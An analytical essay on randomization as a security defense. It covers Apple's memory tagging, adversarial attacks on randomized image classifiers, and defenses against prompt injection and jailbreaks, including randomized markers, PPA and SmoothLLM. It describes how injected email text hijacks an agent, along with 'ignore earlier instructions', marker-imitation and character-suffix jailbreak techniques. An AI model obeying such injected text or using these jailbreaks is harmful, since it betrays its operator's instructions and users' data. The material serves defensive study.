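Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, published in September 2025, describes a system that is always on in the iPhone 17 models and the iPhone Air. It protects the kernel and more than 70 other processes. The allocators first put different types of data in different 16-kilobyte memory pages. Tags then separate smaller blocks of the same type, which page boundaries are too coarse to separate.

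Apple changed two features of Arm's original design that it considered too weak. The original could report a mismatch after a delay, which gave an attacker time to act, so Apple always checks tags before allowing an access. The original also didn't check access to untagged memory, such as a program's global variables. In the enhanced version, code that reaches untagged memory from a tagged region must have that region's tag.

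The tags also have to stay secret. Processors save time by predicting which instructions come next and running them early. They discard the results if the prediction was wrong, but the discarded work can still affect timing. An attacker who can test a guessed tag during this early work learns from the timing whether the tag was right, without causing a crash. Apple cites two research projects, StickyTags and TikTag, that used this kind of leak to bypass tagging in Chrome and the Linux kernel on Google's Pixel devices.

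Apple says it designed its processors so that tag values can't influence this early execution. It also frequently reseeds the generator that picks the tags, so attackers can't predict them. A third measure limits what attackers can learn through Spectre variant 1, which leaks data from wrongly predicted instructions. Apple estimates that attackers would typically need 25 or more suitable pieces of code to have more than a 95% chance of a usable leak.

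Keeping the tag secret doesn't stop an overflow inside a single block. The user's name and the administrator byte are in the same block, so they have the same tag. Apple acknowledges this gap but says such bugs are extremely rare and seldom lead to a complete attack.

#### How well it has held up

Apple's own attack team tested the system from 2020 to 2025. The team tried to adapt real exploit chains, including six that Apple describes, and could not rebuild any of them, even when it substituted new bugs. Testing against new attacks as well as old ones is good practice, but Apple was evaluating its own product.

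In May 2026, the security company Calif announced the first public exploit of the macOS kernel on a machine with this protection, a Mac with Apple's M5 chip. It was a data-only attack that gave an ordinary user full control. Calif found the bugs on 25 April and had a working exploit by 1 May. Mythos Preview helped find the bugs and develop the exploit, but Calif says getting past the new protection also took human experts.

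The exploit combined two bugs, which Apple fixed in macOS 26.6. According to Calif's *Apple MIE exploitation challenge*, one bug leaked leftover data from kernel memory, and the other made the kernel treat one kind of object as another. Calif considers the pair especially powerful, so the exploit doesn't show that most memory bugs would have been enough. But it weakens Apple's claim about cost, since a small team needed less than a week.

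| Method | Does it rely on a secret? | What can still get through | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASLR | Yes | Attacks that need no address; leaked addresses | Limited random bits |
| Patching a flaw | No | Every other flaw | Somebody has to find the flaw first |
| Memory-safe language | No | Many logic errors | Rewriting old code |
| Control-flow integrity | No | Data-only attacks; logic errors | Working out which jumps to permit |
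| Memory tagging | Partly | Overflows within a block; guessed or leaked tags; logic errors | New processors |

### The case for randomizing anyway

Defenders of software diversity reply that a tool can randomize a program without knowing its flaws, while a flaw has to be found before anyone can patch it. There is a lot of old code to protect. *Securing software by enforcing data-flow integrity* observes that most software is written in unsafe languages such as C and C++, and that even programs in safer languages depend on libraries written in them.

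This is a good argument for randomizing addresses, but only against flaws that require the attacker to know an address. Copy Fail was in old code for nearly nine years before it was discovered. Diversity is meant to protect against such unknown flaws, but KASLR gave no protection against this one. PHP2Shell supports the argument better, because ASLR probably helped against the first crude attacks while administrators were still installing the fix.

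AI tools that find flaws easily make fixing them more attractive, but developers still need time to do it, as the backlog from Mythos Preview showed. During that delay, randomization helps against any flaw that an attacker needs an address to exploit. For a flaw like Copy Fail, which does not require one, administrators have to install the patch or disable the affected feature.

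## Randomizing classifiers

A classifier assigns each input to a category. For example, it may name the object in a photograph or decide whether a file is malicious. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, whose behavior depends on numbers called weights that developers set by training the network on labeled examples. The weights usually stay the same after training, so a classifier is a fixed system in the same sense as a web server. An attacker with a copy can try inputs until one gets the wrong label, then send that input to the real system.

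An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) shows a photograph of a king penguin that a network labels correctly. The network labels the same photograph a chihuahua after a change too faint to see.

Attackers usually find such a change with the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's error. They shift every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error, recalculate and repeat, keeping the whole change within a set limit. In most of the tests below, the limit for each color value is 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under attack.

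The three conditions for randomizing apply to classifiers with some adjustments. Researchers normally assume a white-box attacker, who knows the weights and the defense but not the random value the defense will draw for a particular input. Different draws have to defeat different changes to the image, or the attacker can ignore the draw. The defender can limit attempts only on the live system, because nobody can count the attempts an attacker makes on a private copy.

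### Random resizing and padding

Xie and colleagues proposed a simple defense that needs no retraining. For a network that normally takes images of 299 × 299 pixels, it works as follows:

1. The defense picks a random size r from 299 to 330 and resizes the image to r × r pixels.
2. It puts the resized image at a random position in a frame of 331 × 331 pixels and fills the rest with zeros.
3. The network classifies the result.

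An image of size r fits into the frame in (331 − r + 1)² positions. Adding these up over the 32 sizes gives 12,528 patterns, or at most 13.6 bits of randomness. The defense hardly reduces accuracy on ordinary images, because a penguin is still recognizable when it is slightly larger or further to the left. On images that four networks had all classified correctly, accuracy with the defense stayed between 97.3% and 99.3%.

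The researchers tested three attackers, each of whom prepared altered images to defeat a different target. The table gives the accuracy of one of the networks, Inception-v3, with the defense in place. The one-step attack uses the gradient once and changes each color value by up to 10 levels, while the iterative attack recalculates the gradient many times.

| What the attacker prepared for | Accuracy, iterative attack | Accuracy, one-step attack |
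|---|---|---|
| The network without the defense | 96.9% | 52.4% |
| One fixed pattern | 97.4% | 51.8% |
| 21 fixed patterns | 62.9% | 32.8% |

The iterative attack had reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 0%, so 96.9% looked like a great success. Combined with a network already trained on adversarial examples, the defense came second among 107 entries in a 2017 contest, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) also records. The same network without the random layers came 56th.

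The last row of the table should have caused concern, because the defense did about 35 percentage points worse against the iterative attack when the attacker prepared for 21 patterns instead of one. There was no reason to expect an attacker to stop at 21. Xie and colleagues considered an attacker who prepares for all 12,528 patterns but dismissed this as "computationally impossible".

#### Averaging over the draws

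An attacker doesn't have to go through all the patterns. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacked the average instead. Let t be a random transformation, such as one choice of size and position, and let L(t(x)) be the network's error on the transformed image. The attacker wants to raise the average error E[L(t(x))]. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

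∇E[L(t(x))] = E[∇L(t(x))].

So at each step the attacker can draw some random transformations, calculate the gradient for each, average the results and change the image accordingly. This method is called expectation over transformation. The average over a modest sample points in roughly the right direction, and the errors tend to cancel out over many steps.

It reduced the accuracy of the defended Inception-v3 from 32.8% to 0.0%, with the usual limit of 8 steps. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network got the image wrong in all ten trials, each with a new random draw. They also chose the wrong label in advance, which is harder than causing any mistake. If each draw had even a 1% chance of classifying an image correctly, the network would have classified nearly 10% of the images correctly at least once in ten draws.

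In terms of the k-layout game, the 12,528 resizing and padding patterns were the layouts, and one exploit worked against practically all of them. The attacker needed only one try on the live system and never learned which layout had been drawn. Resizing and padding disrupted images prepared for one particular pattern, but the network had the same weaknesses under every pattern.

Other random defenses failed in the same way. Stochastic activation pruning switches off randomly chosen parts of the network each time it runs, and its developers had tested it only with a one-step attack. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at each step and reduced its accuracy to 0%. Another team had transformed images by randomly dropping pixels or replacing small patches, and had considered it "particularly crucial" that the attacker didn't know the random choices. Accuracy with the team's strongest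 defense also fell to 0%.

These defenses had what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. The adversarial examples still existed, but the standard search couldn't find them because it was following the wrong directions. Seven of nine defenses accepted at a leading machine learning conference in 2018 depended on this effect. Some used randomness, and others made the gradient hard to calculate in other ways. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

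The two defenses that held up used adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the network to label them correctly. One of them kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten categories. That is far from secure, but that accuracy comes from changing what the network responds to, not from a random draw.

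### Two classifiers with different weaknesses

A defender could choose at random between classifiers that make different mistakes, instead of resizing the image and keeping the same classifier. Suppose an attacker can fool classifier A on a certain image only with change a, and classifier B only with change b. The attacker has to pick one change before the defender draws a classifier.

| | Defender draws A | Defender draws B |
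|---|---|---|
| Attacker uses a | Wrong label | Correct label |
| Attacker uses b | Correct label | Wrong label |

This is the k-layout game with two layouts. A defender who always uses the same classifier loses every time, but one who picks A or B with equal probability halves the attacker's chance of success, even if the attacker knows both networks.

In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a general argument. They treat classification as a game in which the defender wants few errors and the attacker wants many. The attacker incurs a small penalty for changing inputs, which represents limited resources or the risk of detection. Without randomness, the game has no stable outcome, because every classifier has a best attack, and the classifier that handles that attack best has a different best attack.

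Their theorem shows that for any deterministic classifier h₁, some random mixture of classifiers has a strictly lower worst-case risk. The mixture combines h₁ with h₂, the best classifier against the best attack on h₁, and puts a large enough weight on h₁.

In the paper's toy example of the mixture's trade-off, an attacker can push eight points across a classifier's boundary. Adversarial training moves the boundary, which prevents five of these attacks but makes four new ones possible, leaving seven. A fifty-fifty mixture leaves two of the old attacks fully effective, makes the other six work half the time and adds three new ones that also work half the time. The average number of successful attacks is then 2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5.

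The theorem assumes two categories and an attacker who doesn't randomize, and it doesn't show how much better the mixture is. No one can calculate an exact best attack or best reply for a large neural network, so Pinot and colleagues built an approximation. They gave the first network adversarial training and trained the second on adversarial examples made to fool the first. Using the second network 20% of the time, they reported 55% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone.

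#### An average that fools neither

Pinot and colleagues had tested their mixture with an attack that averaged over the two networks, as Athalye and colleagues had recommended. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that this was the wrong attack for a mixture of separate networks.

Suppose an attacker may move an image a distance of 1 in any direction. Moving it 0.8 to the east fools network A, and moving it 0.8 to the north fools network B. An attack that follows the average of these directions moves the image northeast, but a move of length 1 to the northeast goes only about 0.71 east and 0.71 north, so it fools neither network. The mixture therefore appears secure, although a move straight to the east would have fooled it half the time. More computation doesn't help, because the attack still follows the average direction. When Dbouk and Shanbhag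 restarted the attack ten times from random points, the mixture looked slightly more robust.

Their own attack, ARC, goes through the networks one at a time, starting with the one the defender uses most. It looks for a change that fools the current network and keeps the change only if the mixture's expected accuracy doesn't rise. The table shows the results for a small network called ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10.

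| Defense | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One network with adversarial training | Standard iterative attack | 45.7% |
| Mixture of two networks | Averaging attack | 61.1% |
| Mixture of two networks | ARC | 40.7% |

The mixture did worse than its first network alone. Dbouk and Shanbhag got the same result with five network designs and four sets of images. When they measured robustness with ARC, the best policy was to use the first network every time.

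They also tested three networks from a method that trains networks to have different weaknesses. Each network correctly classified about 87% of images that had been changed to fool one of the others, which suggests a lot of variety. If no change could fool more than one of the three, choosing among them at random would give the right answer about two-thirds of the time on images that all three normally get right. Under ARC, accuracy was 14.9%. Changes that fool several networks at once must therefore have been common, but attacks aimed at one network aren't designed to find them. To test whether the variety is real, a defender has to look for a single input that fools all the networks.

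### When mixing helps, and by how much

In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023), the same researchers worked out exactly when a mixture of two classifiers is better than either alone. They sorted every image into one of five groups, depending on what an attacker can do within the allowed change.

| What the attacker can do | Share of images | Success against a fifty-fifty mixture |
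|---|---|---|
| Fool either network, but never both with one change | s | 1/2 |
| Fool both with one change | b | 1 |
| Fool only the first network | u₁ | 1/2 |
| Fool only the second network | u₂ | 1/2 |
| Fool neither | the rest | 0 |

Let η₁ and η₂ be the risks of the two networks, meaning the share of images on which an attacker can fool each one. Then η₁ = s + b + u₁ and η₂ = s + b + u₂. The risk of the mixture is

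s/2 + b + u₁/2 + u₂/2 = (η₁ + η₂ − s)/2.

This is lower than both η₁ and η₂ exactly when s is greater than the difference between them. If both networks have a risk of 60% and no change fools both, then s is 60% and the mixture's risk is 30%, as in the halving example. If s is only 10%, the mixture's risk is 55%, which is hardly an improvement on 60%.

The formula explains why the mixture proposed by Pinot and colleagues failed. Its second network had no adversarial training of its own, so an attacker could fool it on almost every image. In the ResNet-20 test, the two networks' risks were about 54% and 100%, so the mixture could help only if s exceeded 46% of all images, or about five-sixths of those on which the first network was vulnerable. Dbouk and Shanbhag also proved that the best weighting for two classifiers is either equal or puts all the weight on one. If a test produces a unique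 best weighting of 90 to 10, as the test using the averaging attack did, it must have missed some successful attacks.

For a larger mixture, they proved a limit. With the risks in increasing order, η₁ ≤ η₂ ≤ … ≤ η_M, no choice of probabilities can bring the mixture's risk below the smallest of

η₁, η₂/2, η₃/3, …, η_M/M.

Five networks with a risk of 58% each could therefore reach a risk of 11.6% at best, and only if no change fooled two of them. Real mixtures have a much higher risk. Dbouk and Shanbhag developed a training method, BARRE, that generates adversarial examples against the whole mixture and trains each new network on them. With five ResNet-20 networks, it raised robust accuracy under ARC from 42.0% to 47.4%, which leaves a risk of 52.6%. Training five networks separately from different starting points gave a robust accuracy of 45.8%.

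So a mixture can help, but an ordinary ensemble, which runs all its networks and combines their outputs, achieves most of this gain of about five points without randomness. With four ResNet-20 networks, such an ensemble had 46.3% robust accuracy and the BARRE mixture had 46.4%, but the mixture needed only a quarter of the computation because it ran one network per image. A random mixture is also guaranteed to be at least as robust as its weakest member, while an ordinary ensemble has no such guarantee.

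### Switching between models

Other researchers have explicitly presented switching between models as moving target defense. MTDeep, by Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019), picks one of several networks at random for each image. It sets the probabilities by solving a game in which the defender serves both ordinary users and attackers, so they depend on each network's accuracy on normal images as well as its robustness. The attacks in the game were built against individual networks, and MTDeep reduced the errors they caused on three image datasets.

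Morphence (Amich and Eshete, 2021) keeps a pool of networks derived from one base network and replaces the whole pool after a fixed number of queries. Amich and Eshete tested it on two image datasets against two white-box attacks and three black-box attacks, in which the attacker can only send inputs and observe the answers. They reported better results than adversarial training in every case.

Replacing the pool should disrupt an attacker who gradually improves an image by querying the live system, just as changing a key disrupts a byte-by-byte search. It helps less against an attacker who builds similar pools privately and looks for an image change that fools most of them. Whether such a change exists depends on how much the networks differ, and networks derived from the same base may share many weaknesses. ARC-style attacks on the whole mixture are therefore a better test of both systems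 than attacks on one network at a time.

### A guarantee from averaging

Randomized smoothing uses random noise but doesn't rely on keeping anything about the model secret from the attacker. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) presented the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds separate random noise to each, classifies them all and takes a majority vote. If the vote is too close, the system can decline to answer.

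The noise follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. No change to the image smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the winner. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve to its left, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the color values. In the worst case the runner-up gets all the remaining votes, so p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

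For example, suppose σ = 0.5, with color values running from 0 to 1, and 90% of noisy copies get the winning label. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, R is 0.64. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, so an attacker could change each by nearly 3 steps out of 255 without changing the label. Changing every value by 8 steps, the limit in most of the tests above, is a change of size 1.74. To guarantee the label against a change that large with the same noise, more than 99.97% of noisy copies would have to agree.

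The formula has a geometric explanation. The noisy copies form a round cloud centered on the image. If 90% of the cloud is on the correct side of a flat boundary, the center is 1.28σ from that boundary. An attacker who moves the image moves the whole cloud, and has to move it by 1.28σ before half of it is on the wrong side. Real networks have complicated boundaries, but Cohen and colleagues proved that the correct label never loses votes faster than it would with a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's move.

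Even if the attacker knows the weights, the amount of noise and the exact value of p_A, a small change can't move enough of the cloud to change the result. The guarantee applies to the average over all possible noise, which is a fixed function of the image. Random sampling is only a way to estimate that average.

The defender can't run infinitely many copies, so the guarantee holds only at a chosen confidence level. If all of 100 copies get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 93.3%, which gives a radius of 0.75 with σ = 0.5. This estimate requires fresh noise each time. If the defender reused the same 100 noise patterns and the attacker knew them, the attacker could fit the image to those patterns, and the copies would no longer be a fair sample. Smoothing also requires running the network 100 times instead of once.

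### Asking again until the answer changes

A randomized classifier can give different answers to the same input, so an attacker can resend an input until the classifier gives the answer they want. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the nag factor, after children who repeat a request until their parents give in.

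Suppose a spam filter draws new random values for every message and catches a certain message with probability p. The draws are independent, so the probability of catching it twice in a row is p × p, and the probability of catching it n times in a row is pⁿ. With p = 0.99 and n = 100,

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

A filter that is right 99% of the time therefore has a 37% chance of stopping every copy, and the spammer doesn't need to know how the filter works.

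| Chance of catching one copy | All of 10 copies | All of 100 copies | All of 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A deterministic filter gives the same answer every time, so if it catches the message once, it catches all 1,000 copies. Fixing the random values in advance prevents the attacker from getting another draw by resending the message, without changing the filter's expected accuracy on a single try.

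This reverses the usual result for memory addresses, where drawing afresh after each guess helps the defender slightly.

Lucas and colleagues measured the effect on randomized smoothing by classifying 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouping the results into votes. With repeated tries, the random version became less accurate than one that used the same noise every time, even with 100 copies per vote. The difference comes from images where the vote is close.

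A defender could calculate the random values from a secret key and the image, so that resending the image would give the same answer. But changing a single pixel would produce new random values, so the attacker could send 100 nearly identical images instead.

#### Does the randomness do any work?

Lucas and colleagues also argue that randomness adds little even against a white-box attacker who doesn't resend anything. They took three randomized defenses, made a version of each that used the same random seed for every prediction, and attacked both the originals and the fixed-seed versions.

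- Randomized smoothing: the two versions were about equally robust once each vote used at least five noisy copies. The fixed version loses its mathematical guarantee, but the attack did not benefit from this.
- An energy-based model, which adds noise to an image and then adjusts it to look more like the training data: the two versions were nearly identical.
- DiffPure, which adds noise and then removes it with an image-generating model: robust accuracy fell from 88% with random noise to 67% with one fixed seed.

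They conclude that making a defense deterministic does not reduce its robustness, but a loss of 21 points in one of three cases contradicts this. Accuracy recovered when DiffPure cycled through a few seeds in a fixed order, reaching 83% with two seeds and the original 88% with three. So DiffPure needed some variety in its noise, but the noise did not have to be unpredictable or drawn from a huge number of possibilities.

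It isn't clear whether changing the noise made DiffPure harder to fool or only confused the attack's gradient calculations, as in the defenses that Athalye and colleagues broke. Attacking the three-seed version with an image optimized for all three seeds at once would show which. If accuracy stays near 88%, changing the noise does make DiffPure harder to fool.

Lucas and colleagues also complain that randomness makes defenses hard to test. With a deterministic classifier, a tester can pick a few directions in which to change an image, try a grid of points along them and check whether a gradient attack finds the same weaknesses. The researchers did this with a deterministic defense that others had already broken. Of the images that at least one method showed to be vulnerable, one run of the gradient attack found 63% and the grid found 95%. On an undefended network, the figures were 92% and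 98%. The wider gap on the defended network shows that the defense kept the gradient attack from finding adversarial examples that were still there.

This is a good reason to publish a fixed-seed version alongside any random defense, but not to use the fixed version everywhere. Black-box attackers improve their inputs by comparing the answers to slightly different queries, and Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that random answers make those comparisons less reliable.

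All the robust accuracies here date from 2023 or earlier. They are upper limits, because a better attack can lower the figure for an existing defense, as ARC did for the mixture of two networks. Only smoothing's guarantee holds against new attacks, and it covers only small changes to the input.

### One success or the average

Pinot and colleagues' theorem about mixtures concerns the average success of a single attempt on each input, while Lucas and colleagues' nag factor concerns the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds, so the two groups are partly measuring different things.

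Take the two classifiers from the halving example, with a new draw for every message. If a spammer sends one altered message to each of a million people, about 500,000 messages get through instead of a million, and the mixture has halved the damage. If a criminal needs just one malicious file to get into a company, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1/2)ⁿ,

which is 75% after two attempts and 99.9% after ten. Drawing one classifier and keeping it doesn't solve this, because the criminal can try change a and then change b.

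The mixture helps only if the company strictly limits attempts. If the company blocks a sender after three suspicious files, the criminal still has an 87.5% chance of success, and a criminal with several accounts gets more than three tries. To keep the chance below 5% over three attempts, each attempt must succeed less than 1.7% of the time. That would take a mixture of 60 equally likely networks, even if no change could fool more than one of them.

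## Randomizing the prompts and inputs of language models

A language model receives text, called a prompt, and writes a continuation. Many companies now connect these models to email, files and other tools so that the models can act as well as write, and developers call the result an agent. An agent's prompt usually combines its operator's instructions with text from elsewhere, such as a web page to summarize. Prompt injection is text in this outside material that the model follows as if it were an instruction from the operator.

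Suppose a company uses an agent to summarize incoming emails. An outsider sends an email that includes, among ordinary sentences, a request to forward the customer list. If the agent forwards the list, the outsider has taken control of the agent without any memory error. In a related attack, the jailbreak, the user tries to make a model break its developer's rules.

### Instructions and data in one channel

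Prompt injection resembles code injection, which is possible because instructions and data share a computer's memory. A language model likewise receives its operator's instructions and an outsider's email as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

An operator can put markers around the email and tell the model to treat everything between them as data. But an attacker who knows the markers can write a fake end marker and put an instruction after it, so the instruction appears to come from the operator. Choosing the markers at random prevents this, much as a secret key prevents an attacker from writing valid code under instruction-set randomization.

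The two defenses differ when the attacker doesn't have the key. Injected code then decodes to nonsense, but a language model can still read everything between the markers, and only another sentence in its prompt instructs it not to obey what it reads. Random markers therefore stop attacks that have to imitate a marker, but the model may still follow an instruction that stays inside the data section.

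### Is prompt injection unavoidable?

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, claim to prove that no defense inside such a model can prevent prompt injection perfectly. Their argument has three parts:

1. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a word gets the same embedding whether the operator or an attacker wrote it. The model therefore can't always tell where its input came from.
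2. The model has to use the outside text to do its job, so that text affects the same computation that decides whether to refuse a request or use a tool.
3. Anyone can express the same meaning in a practically unlimited number of ways, and training covers only some of them.

The first part uses a standard result from statistics. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, even the best possible detector makes errors at a rate of

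P = (1 − TV)/2.

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical patterns inside the model and 1 if their patterns never overlap. If TV is 0.9, the best detector is wrong 5% of the time.

The formula is sound, but the proof goes wrong when it combines the three parts. It shows that training on a limited number of examples can't guarantee correct behavior on the rest, then concludes that the model must fail on some of them. This doesn't follow, because a program tested on 1,000 numbers may also work on all the others. A model that refused every tool request would be useless, but it would always satisfy the paper's security rule.

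The rule requires the model's decisions to stay the same when someone rewrites the outside text without changing its meaning. A model could obey this rule and still be vulnerable to prompt injection, for example if it forwarded the customer list whenever an email contained a request for it, however the request was worded. The rule is more relevant to jailbreaks that use disguised spelling or strings of meaningless characters.

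The paper's experiments don't close these gaps. Pant and colleagues compared the internal patterns that 300 system prompts (operators' instructions) and 300 user messages produced in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Their statistic, which is zero when two distributions are identical, was 0.61 at the first layer, peaked at 0.91 and fell to 0.76 at the last. They interpret this as substantial overlap throughout, but two completely separate groups can also produce values in this range. They then tried five injection techniques on Llama and another small model, Mistral 7B. The attacks changed the wording and length of the answers, but both models refused all five.

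It is still reasonable to warn that nobody can certify a model as safe just by training and testing it. Pant and colleagues themselves say that imperfect defenses are still worth having. Their proof doesn't cover systems that decide outside the model which tools an agent may use, and such a system is practical for the email agent. Separate software could stop the agent from sending the customer list to outsiders, even if the agent obeys the email.

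### Random markers around the user's text

Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, proposed a defense called Polymorphic Prompt Assembling (PPA). For each request, it works as follows:

1. The agent picks a pair of markers, one for the beginning and one for the end, at random from a list.
2. It puts the user's text between them.
3. It names the markers in its instructions and tells the model to ignore any commands between them.

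The method needs no retraining and takes about 0.06 milliseconds per request. Let n be the number of pairs in the list, and let f be the average chance that an attack succeeds even with the wrong marker. If a correct guess always works, an attacker who knows the list succeeds with probability

P = 1/n + ((n − 1)/n) × f = f + (1 − f)/n.

This has the same form as the earlier formula for attacks that don't need a memory address. With PPA's 84 pairs and f = 5%, P is 6.1%. A million equally good pairs would reduce it only to 5.0001%.

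Wang and colleagues therefore worked mainly on reducing f. They tested 100 pairs of markers, kept the 20 best, had a language model write variations on them and tested those too. Long markers with explicit labels such as "BEGIN" worked best. Emoji markers never reduced the success rate below 10%, perhaps because the model processed them as decoration.

The wording of the operator's instructions mattered even more. For the same list of markers, attacks on GPT-3.5 succeeded 21% of the time under the best of five instructions and 95% of the time under the worst. The markers were equally hard to guess in both cases, so most of the protection came from clear instructions.

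#### The 98% figure

The main test combined the best markers with the best instructions. Wang and colleagues collected 1,200 attacks of 12 kinds, including direct commands, orders to ignore earlier instructions, false claims that the task was finished, role-playing, disguised text and instructions split into pieces. They ran each attack five times against each of four models, whose task was to summarize a text.

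| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.83% |
| GPT-4 | 1.92% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.28% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.17% |

PPA stopped over 98% of attacks only on the two GPT models, although the paper claims that rate across models. On Llama, role-playing attacks succeeded 33% of the time and orders to ignore earlier instructions succeeded 25% of the time.

The test used attacks from earlier research and variations on them. Wang and colleagues left attackers who adapt to PPA for future work, so the test measures how well PPA handles known attacks, not how hard it is to find a new one.

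### A new pair for every request

PPA's list of markers is public, and the agent keeps reusing it. If a model reveals a pair of markers in one answer, an attacker can put the same pair in later requests and wait for it to come up again. *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (Dorzhiev and Liu, 2026) replaces the list with markers generated for each request. The agent hashes the time, a session identifier and 16 random bytes into markers with 96 bits each, which adds only 2.7 microseconds per request.

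They compared the two versions on Llama 3.3 70B with 16 fixed texts, one of them a harmless control. They ran two of the texts 100 times with each version and the rest 30 times. The table shows only the texts that led to a successful attack or a leaked marker in at least one version.

| Attack | Success, fixed list | Success, new pair | Leaks, fixed list | Leaks, new pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised spelling and urgency | 88% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
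| Instruction split into pieces | 87% | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| Combination of techniques | 40% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Two answers requested | 13% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Direct command | 10% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Role-playing | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Manipulated context | 9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Request to repeat the markers | 7% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation markers | 0% | 0% | 47% | 0% |

The differences for the disguised and split instructions are too large to be chance. Most of the others are less certain. Dorzhiev and Liu give a margin of error of 9 percentage points for a 50% success rate in 30 runs, but their formula gives about 17. The combined attack's fall from 12 successes to six is therefore weak evidence. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the only other model they tested, the disguised attack's success rate fell from 45% to 38%, which could also be chance.

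#### Why fewer attacks succeeded

The disguised attack leaked no markers from either version, so leaks can't explain why its success rate fell from 88% to 38%. The attack with imitation markers made the fixed-list version leak 47% of the time, but it never got the model to follow the injected instruction. Generating new markers eliminated those leaks, which is useful against an attacker who would use leaked markers in a later attack. No attacker in this test could do that, because every attack was a fixed text.

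A more likely explanation is the design of the new markers. They all share one long format with clear labels for the beginning and the end, while the list contains 84 designs of varying quality. Wang and colleagues had already found that models respond better to some designs than others.

A simple control would separate the effect of the markers' new format from the effect of changing them between runs. Dorzhiev and Liu could generate one pair in the new format and use it for all 100 runs. If the disguised attack still succeeded 38% of the time, changing the markers between runs would have contributed nothing to the improvement on that attack.

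#### The remaining 38%

An attacker has practically no chance of guessing a 96-bit marker, and the disguised attack revealed no markers. In the formula for P, the term (1 − f)/n is almost zero, so the whole 38% is f. The attacker didn't need the secret because the model obeyed an instruction it had been told to treat as data.

More bits or more frequent changes can't reduce that figure. The defender has to change how the model responds to the instruction, filter it out beforehand or limit what the model can do if it obeys.

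Generating new markers also doesn't stop a model from revealing them. The direct request for the markers worked every time with both versions. The new version limits the damage because a leaked pair is useless for the next request, but an operator who wants to keep the markers private has to remove them from the model's answers.

### SmoothLLM and the fragility of early jailbreaks

An earlier defense randomized the user's text. In 2023, researchers found that they could make chatbots answer harmful requests by adding a suffix of mostly meaningless characters that a program had optimized for the purpose. Robey and colleagues noticed that these suffixes stopped working if a few characters changed. In *SmoothLLM* (2023), they report that inserting 10% more characters into a suffix, or replacing a continuous 10% of it, cut its success rate to below 1%.

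SmoothLLM applies the idea of randomized smoothing to text. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each and sends the copies to the model. A judge then labels each answer as a successful jailbreak or not, and SmoothLLM returns one of the answers whose label matches the majority. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that SmoothLLM can be used with any language model because it needs no access to the model's weights.

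Voting helps only if the random changes usually break the attack. Suppose SmoothLLM uses seven copies, and the attack works on each with probability p, independently of the others. The attack wins the vote if it works on at least four:

P(win) = C(7,4)p⁴(1−p)³ + C(7,5)p⁵(1−p)² + C(7,6)p⁶(1−p) + p⁷.

The attack succeeds 0.3% of the time if p is 10%, and 99.7% of the time if p is 90%. An attacker therefore needs a prompt that usually still works after the changes, but doesn't have to predict which characters will change. An optimized suffix rarely still works, because it depends on exact characters. But a persuasive request in ordinary English is still readable with one letter in ten wrong, and a capable model can often work out what it means.

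The defense also takes a lot of computation. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) describes a version that makes six copies, so the model has to write six answers for each one the user sees. The vote also depends on the judge, since *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) notes that SmoothLLM assumes access to something that can recognize a successful jailbreak. If the judge makes the same mistake on most of the answers, the vote will be wrong too.

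Researchers still use SmoothLLM for comparison. In *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested SmoothLLM and eight other defenses against 20 attacks on 11 models, including GPT-5.2. They found that defenses can reduce harmful answers while making a model worse at ordinary tasks, and can sometimes turn a safe answer into a harmful one. They also warn that an attack may fail because the model can't understand the altered request. A defense that scrambles text could block attacks this way without making the model any better at refusing.

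The original result therefore showed only that random changes break suffixes optimized for an unchanged prompt, much as random resizing broke images prepared for an undefended classifier.

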